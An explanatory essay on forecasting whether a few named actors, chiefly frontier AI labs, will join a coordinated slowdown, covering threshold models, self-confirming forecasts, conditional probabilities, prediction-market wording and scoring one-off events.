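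Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue if perplexity were capped. Among open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose an estimated 52 percent as fast at a fixed perplexity as at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same holds for the leading labs, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that it does, especially since labs under a cap could improve their models only in other ways.

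Four labs could therefore all stay within a perplexity limit and still advance at different speeds. A lab that had shifted its effort to reinforcement learning would give up less than the others, yet its rivals would still count it as participating. According to Constantin, OpenAI had also not said where the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

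### Reading thresholds from one weekend

If any four labs speak one after another, their order will fit thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and 3, as in Granovetter's riot, even if they ignore one another completely. On September 12, Anthropic spoke first, followed by SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so their statements would fit those thresholds too. But joining after three others shows only that a lab's threshold was no higher than 3. To learn that it was exactly 3, an observer would have to see the lab hold out when only two others had joined.

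There is some evidence that Musk held out, and it counts against a simple threshold based on the number of labs. In June, Anthropic asked labs to prepare for a coordinated slowdown, and by September 9 OpenAI was publicly calling for a slower race. Musk still hadn't joined them, so if he was waiting for a certain number of labs, it was more than two. Amodei's essay didn't raise the number, because Anthropic was already one of the two, yet Musk endorsed it within about an hour. He may have thought the earlier calls were too vague to count. Otherwise, something other than the number of labs changed his mind, such as the essay's argument, its author or the growing pressure from Congress.

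It could matter that the author was Amodei. He believes that the leading company has more power to pull others upward, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, judged that Anthropic was winning the race in September. Because Anthropic was also preparing to go public, Karpf saw its lead as a reason for distrust, and he questioned whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. If Karpf and Amodei are both right about Anthropic's position, the lab with the most influence over a slowdown also has the most to gain from a pace that keeps its rivals behind.

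The crowd model describes one side of that Saturday well. Calling for a slowdown gets safer as more labs join, just as rioting gets safer as the crowd grows. Anthropic had faced accusations of hype and "doomerism" for its warnings about AI, and such accusations are harder to direct at one company when its three biggest rivals agree with it. Public statements are therefore probably complements, with each one making it easier for other labs to speak. Restraint in training is different because a lab can gain ground while its rivals hold back, which gives it a reason to free-ride.

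A threshold model also treats joining as a yes-or-no choice. That was adequate for the endorsements, but slowing down can mean a 14-day wait, a six-week delay or the years Lifland has in mind. Labs that all say yes may have agreed to very different things, and a lab that would match a rival's two-week delay might refuse to match one of two years.

One weekend can't show how often such an appeal succeeds. People remember September 12 because all four labs joined in, but the same appeal had failed to bring in everyone before, since Musk was absent from earlier calls. The labs were the same each time, but by September the Hugging Face incident, a researcher's resignation and an approaching election had made it more awkward for them to stay silent. Any of these could have changed a lab's answer even if no other lab had spoken.

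## How to forecast whether a few named actors will join

Publishing a forecast about a few named actors can change what they do, because they can read it. On October 10, 2026, traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month at 40 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). Anthropic's leaders and their rivals could all read that figure. A lab that would pause only alongside Anthropic might have taken it as encouragement, while a lab hoping to gain an advantage might have seen an opportunity.

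### Forecasts that come true after publication

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this problem made accurate economic forecasting impossible, because people would react to any authoritative forecast and so falsify it. Two papers answered him in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* studied prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon studied election forecasts. Both showed that a forecast can influence people and still come true if their reactions are continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

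Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the proof with a drawing. Let R(x) be the share of people who take part after a forecaster publishes x. The drawing is a square with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the result on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 100 percent. The line R starts on the left edge, at or above the bottom left corner, and ends on the right edge, at or below the top right corner. Anyone who draws this line without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal between those two corners. Where the line touches the diagonal, R(x) = x, and a forecast of x comes true.

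This is the same diagonal as in the threshold model. If everyone believes the forecast and acts on it, R equals the threshold distribution F, and the self-confirming forecasts are that model's equilibria.

The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but it doesn't show that anyone can find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that the forecaster would have to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

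Critics have also attacked the assumption that R is continuous. John Barrow objected in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that the theorem Simon used "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". The objection matters little in an electorate of a million, where one voter is a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, as long as voters don't all change their minds at the same figure. Among five actors, every step in R is at least 20 percentage points high, so R can jump over the diagonal without touching it.

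### Five actors read a forecast

Suppose five actors have thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4. A forecaster publishes the total number who will join, and each actor joins if that number is at least its threshold.

| Forecast | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number who join | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

A forecast that one actor will join comes true, and so does a forecast of five. A forecast of two leads three to join, because it meets the thresholds of the instigator and the two actors whose threshold is 2.

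A correct forecast exists here even though R is not continuous, because the actors' choices are strategic complements, meaning that a higher forecast never lowers participation. A forecaster can find one by starting from zero and repeatedly replacing the forecast with the participation it would produce. The forecast never falls during this process, so it must settle, in this case at 1.

The jump still makes small errors serious. Without a forecast, the instigator acts alone, since nobody has a threshold of 1. If a forecaster mistakenly publishes 2, three actors join. The actor with threshold 3 sees them and joins too, followed by the actor with threshold 4. An error of one participant has brought in the whole group. In a large crowd with a smooth curve, the effect of such a small error would usually disappear.

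A record of accuracy can't show whether the forecaster should have published 1 or 5, since both would have been accurate. Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2024) discuss this problem for groups whose members depend on one another in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy is indifferent between correct forecasts, even if one leads to success for everyone and another to failure. The forecaster could instead publish the whole table rather than a single number. Góis and colleagues note that presenting several scenarios can be more transparent, but people may ignore a message that is too complicated. A table with six columns is probably simple enough for five governments.

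### When a forecaster names the participants

If a forecast gives only the number of actors who will join, the actors have to work out which ones will. That can cause trouble when choices are substitutes, as they were for the five firms that each gain from restraint only if exactly three others restrain. If a forecaster announces that four firms will restrain but doesn't name them, each firm may assume that the other four will, and then none restrains.

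If the forecaster instead names firms A, B, C and D, the forecast comes true. Each named firm expects the other three to show restraint and does so too, while firm E expects all four to do so and stays out.

Now suppose the forecaster names only A, B and C. Each expects just two others to restrain, which is too few, so none of the three restrains. D and E each expect three others to restrain, so both do, hoping to be the fourth. The forecast is wrong about all five firms. If the forecaster names D and E instead next time, nobody restrains. The forecaster then predicts that nobody will restrain, and this forecast is correct from then on.

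There are 32 possible forecasts of which firms will show restraint. The five that name exactly four firms come true. The other 27 lead to no restraint after at most two rounds of replacing the forecast with the latest result. Góis and colleagues proved a general version for groups in which everyone trusts the forecaster and people cooperate only when they expect to be pivotal. If the first forecast is random and the forecaster keeps updating it this way, the probability that cooperation ends at zero approaches 1 as the group grows.

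An actor may also defy any public forecast about itself. Suppose a government stays out if a forecaster announces that it will join, and joins if the forecaster announces that it will stay out. Either announcement would be wrong, but an observer who saw it and kept their own forecast private could predict the government's choice perfectly. As *Fixed points and free will* points out, any actor with at least two options could behave this way. A government might do so to avoid looking like a pushover.

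Publishing a probability solves the problem only if the contrarian's reaction changes gradually with the forecast. If it joins with probability 1 − p after a forecast of p, a forecast of 50 percent is correct. But if it always joins after a forecast of 50 percent or less and never joins after a higher one, no forecast is correct.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that the forecaster can get around even this by randomizing. If the forecaster announces 50 percent half the time and 50.1 percent the other half, the contrarian joins half the time, and the forecasts match the results on average. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can learn to make forecasts that are right on average however abruptly people react to them. But such forecasts can still explain none of the variation in what people do. The method also needs many observations, and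 a government that decides only once whether to ratify a treaty doesn't provide them.

### What there is to go on

People who forecast what crowds will do can use base rates and surveys. Cantoni and colleagues could ask a large group of students whether they planned to march, and Dozier could use data from most of the Korean villages to make predictions about the rest. A few unusual people have little effect on the results of such studies.

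A forecaster can't survey a sample of the world's frontier labs and has to rely on their public statements, an estimate of what each stands to gain or lose, whatever is known about their internal disagreements, and at most one trial of the decision. Each kind of evidence can mislead. A stated condition may be a bargaining position, and outsiders often misjudge what an actor wants. Internal politics can also prevent a promise from being kept, since the leader who makes it may not control what the state or company does. For example, the United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty but never ratified it.

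Base rates can still help forecast a single actor's decision. A forecaster might look up how often governments that promise to ratify a treaty do so within five years, then adjust that figure for a particular government. The forecaster has to estimate separately how the other actors will respond to that government's decision.

### Multiplying the right probabilities

Suppose labs A, B and C are considering a joint pause. A forecaster judges that A will join with probability 0.3. If A joins, B will join with probability 0.8, and if both join, C will join with probability 0.7. B won't join without A, and C won't join without both A and B.

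| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody joins | 1 − 0.3 | 70% |
| Only A joins | 0.3 × 0.2 | 6% |
| A and B join | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.3 | 7.2% |
| All three join | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 16.8% |

A forecaster who ignored the links between the labs would multiply their overall chances of joining, which are 30 percent for A, 24 percent (0.3 × 0.8) for B and 16.8 percent for C. This gives a 1.2 percent chance that all three join, about a fourteenth of the correct figure. Ignoring the links also overstates the chance that at least one lab joins, giving 56 percent instead of 30. When choices are substitutes, multiplying can overstate the chance that all the labs join. If B would join only if A did not, and each had an even chance of joining, multiplying would give a 25 percent chance that both join, when the correct figure is zero.

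The table also shows where more information would change the forecast most. If the forecaster learned that A was certain to join, the chance of a joint pause would rise from 16.8 to 56 percent. Learning that B would certainly follow A would raise it only to 21 percent, and learning that C would certainly follow both would raise it to 24 percent.

If A's probability of joining rises from 30 to 60 percent, the chance that all three join doubles to 33.6 percent, provided B and C respond to A as before. Whether they do depends on why they would follow. Suppose A will join only after a serious accident, which has a 30 percent chance of happening, and B and C would react to the accident, not to A. The probabilities in the table would be the same, but if a government paid A to join even without an accident, raising A's chance to 60 percent, the chance of a joint pause would stay at 16.8 percent.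 It is similarly unclear whether the labs that gave endorsements on September 12 influenced one another or responded to the same events.

Conditional forecasts, which say what would happen if something else did, may call for a different kind of expert. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested political forecasters in his book *Expert Political Judgment* and found that those who relied on one big theory, whom he called hedgehogs, did poorly. The economist John Cochrane proposed that hedgehogs understand causes deeply and can therefore make conditional forecasts. In their reply, *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Dan Gardner and Tetlock conceded that the tests had failed to capture this.

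### Participants who use the forecast

In Palacio-Vera's model, "trackers" respond to a forecast by doing what they expect most others to do, and "hermits" do the opposite. If everyone is a tracker, whether a public forecast comes true depends mainly on whether people believe the forecaster. But the model assumes a very large number of people, none of whom considers how their own choice affects anyone else's. In a small group, a single frontier lab can make a forecast of full participation fail by announcing that it won't join.

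*Forecasting with Feedback (2023)* comes closer to this situation by studying a single powerful reader who knows how the forecaster works and allows for it. The forecaster chooses a rule with that reaction in mind. The two can reach an equilibrium if the forecaster is certain enough about how the reader will react. A government that keeps its reactions hard to guess might therefore leave a forecaster without a stable rule to follow.

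Having several forecasters doesn't necessarily help. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) models forecasters who all try to predict an outcome that their predictions affect. Under some conditions the system settled at the best result, but when forecasters revised their predictions too aggressively, it could become unstable or even chaotic.

Participants may also try to influence the forecast. In the group with thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4, an actor that wants everyone to join would like the forecaster to publish 2, and one that wants the effort to fail would prefer 1. If the forecast is a market price, either actor could try to move it by betting. Other traders can profit by betting against a price they think is wrong, but here the price might bring about the outcome it predicts. In Góis and colleagues' model, manipulation is restrained because people stop trusting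 a forecaster whose predictions fail. But a forecast about a one-time decision may influence the actors before anyone discovers that it was wrong.

An actor can also profit from a market about its own choice. Kalshi, another betting site, offers a contract on whether xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind will pause AI work for safety reasons. The rules bar those labs' employees and anyone with important inside information from trading, according to Solflare's listing of the market, *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. But Kalshi's terms list the four labs and *The New York Times* as sources for settling the contract, so a lab's announcement could help settle whether it paused and whether safety was the reason.

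Actors can also take steps that are hard to classify. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that traders bet more than $59 million on whether Polymarket itself would launch its US platform before the end of 2025. In November the company quietly opened the platform to a small group of testers. Traders disagreed about whether this counted as a launch, and the question went to a vote. A lab could create the same confusion by pausing one training run while continuing others.

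### How platforms have asked about AI labs

Most questions about joint restraint count participants without distinguishing between them. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) asked whether at least three labs would commit before 2026 to constraining their AI's capabilities. Manifold's copy of the question lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind as the frontier labs of April 2023. Any three would have sufficed, so a statement without OpenAI would have counted as much as one without Microsoft.

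A broader question on Manifold is whether safety advocates will achieve a global slowdown by the end of 2027. One of its conditions is an agreement among any three of the top five AI-producing countries. An agreement without the United States or China could satisfy that condition, although either country's absence might prevent a global slowdown. Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* avoids this problem with a question about an agreement that includes both countries and restricts frontier AI research before 2027. Traders at one point gave such an agreement a 6 percent chance.

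Other questions resolve yes if any one of the named actors acts. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) required one of the labs to announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. Forecasters gave it 2.5 percent at one point. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027?* stood at 10 percent.

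Kalshi's question is even easier to satisfy, since a pause on any model by any of the four labs counts if the reason is safety. Traders at one point put the probability at 13 percent. By July 30, Axios was reporting that the breach at Hugging Face had, in Altman's words, forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. That would seem to satisfy the criterion, but a forecaster can learn little from it about whether the labs would pause together.

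For the invented labs A, B and C, the forecast depends a lot on how the question is worded. There is a 30 percent chance that at least one joins, a 24 percent chance that at least two join, and a 16.8 percent chance that all three join. We can't tell from these figures how B would respond to A. It would be more useful to forecast whether OpenAI will halt frontier training for at least six weeks by a given date, and whether Anthropic will do the same within two months if OpenAI does. Outside evaluators could settle both questions, so that neither lab judges its own conduct.

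### Scoring an event that happens once

A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the true chance of a joint pause is 16.8 percent. One forecaster gives that figure, and another, who multiplied the unconditional probabilities, gives 1.2 percent.

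| Result | Score for 16.8% | Score for 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
| No joint pause | 0.028 | 0.0001 |
| Joint pause | 0.69 | 0.98 |

There is an 83 percent chance that no joint pause happens, in which case the worse forecaster gets the better score. Both forecasters expected no pause, so an observer who had thought them equally likely to be right should still give the better one a 46 percent chance of being right. If the pause does happen, that chance rises to 93 percent. A single event can therefore be strong evidence when a forecaster had nearly ruled it out.

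Over ten independent questions like this one, the better forecaster would have the better total score about 84 percent of the time. But three particular labs are unlikely to face ten independent decisions about a joint pause, so the other nine questions would have to be about other actors. Scores on those questions would measure the forecaster's general skill rather than knowledge of these labs.

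A long record of calibrated forecasts doesn't prove that the forecaster understands the events. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 20 percent chance happen about 20 percent of the time. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2022) shows how to guarantee calibration by choosing each forecast so that the expected track record can only improve. Calibration describes a set of forecasts, so a single forecast of 16.8 percent cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated.

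Scores can also reward a forecaster for influencing the result. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules (2023)* considers scoring rules under which forecasters do best by stating their true beliefs, if their forecasts don't affect the outcome. Under these rules, a forecaster has no reason to revise a self-confirming forecast after seeing how people respond, but a different forecast might have changed the outcome and scored better. In one of Perdomo's examples, an event is 1 percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or less, and 1 point less likely if it is higher. Forecasts of about 50 percent are almost exactly right but get an average Brier score of 0.25, the worst possible in this example. A forecast of zero makes the event happen only 1 percent of the time and scores 0.01. In a case like this, a forecaster paid for accuracy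 would have a reason to tell everyone that nobody will join.

Breaking a joint forecast into parts produces more predictions that can be scored. Someone forecasting whether labs A, B and C will join could also predict what each will say publicly, when it will decide and whether it will admit evaluators. But the most important predictions may go untested. If A stays out, which is 70 percent likely, nobody learns whether B would have followed. The figure for C can be tested only if both A and B join, which has a 24 percent chance.

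The deadline also affects the forecast. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) put the chance of a joint statement by three labs before 2026 at 10 percent in one reading and 0.5 percent in a later one. Such a forecast naturally falls as time runs out, so much of that drop need not reflect any new insight into the labs. The four labs endorsed a slower pace less than nine months after the deadline, but they did so in separate statements without a shared commitment, which might not have satisfied the question even if it had still been open.
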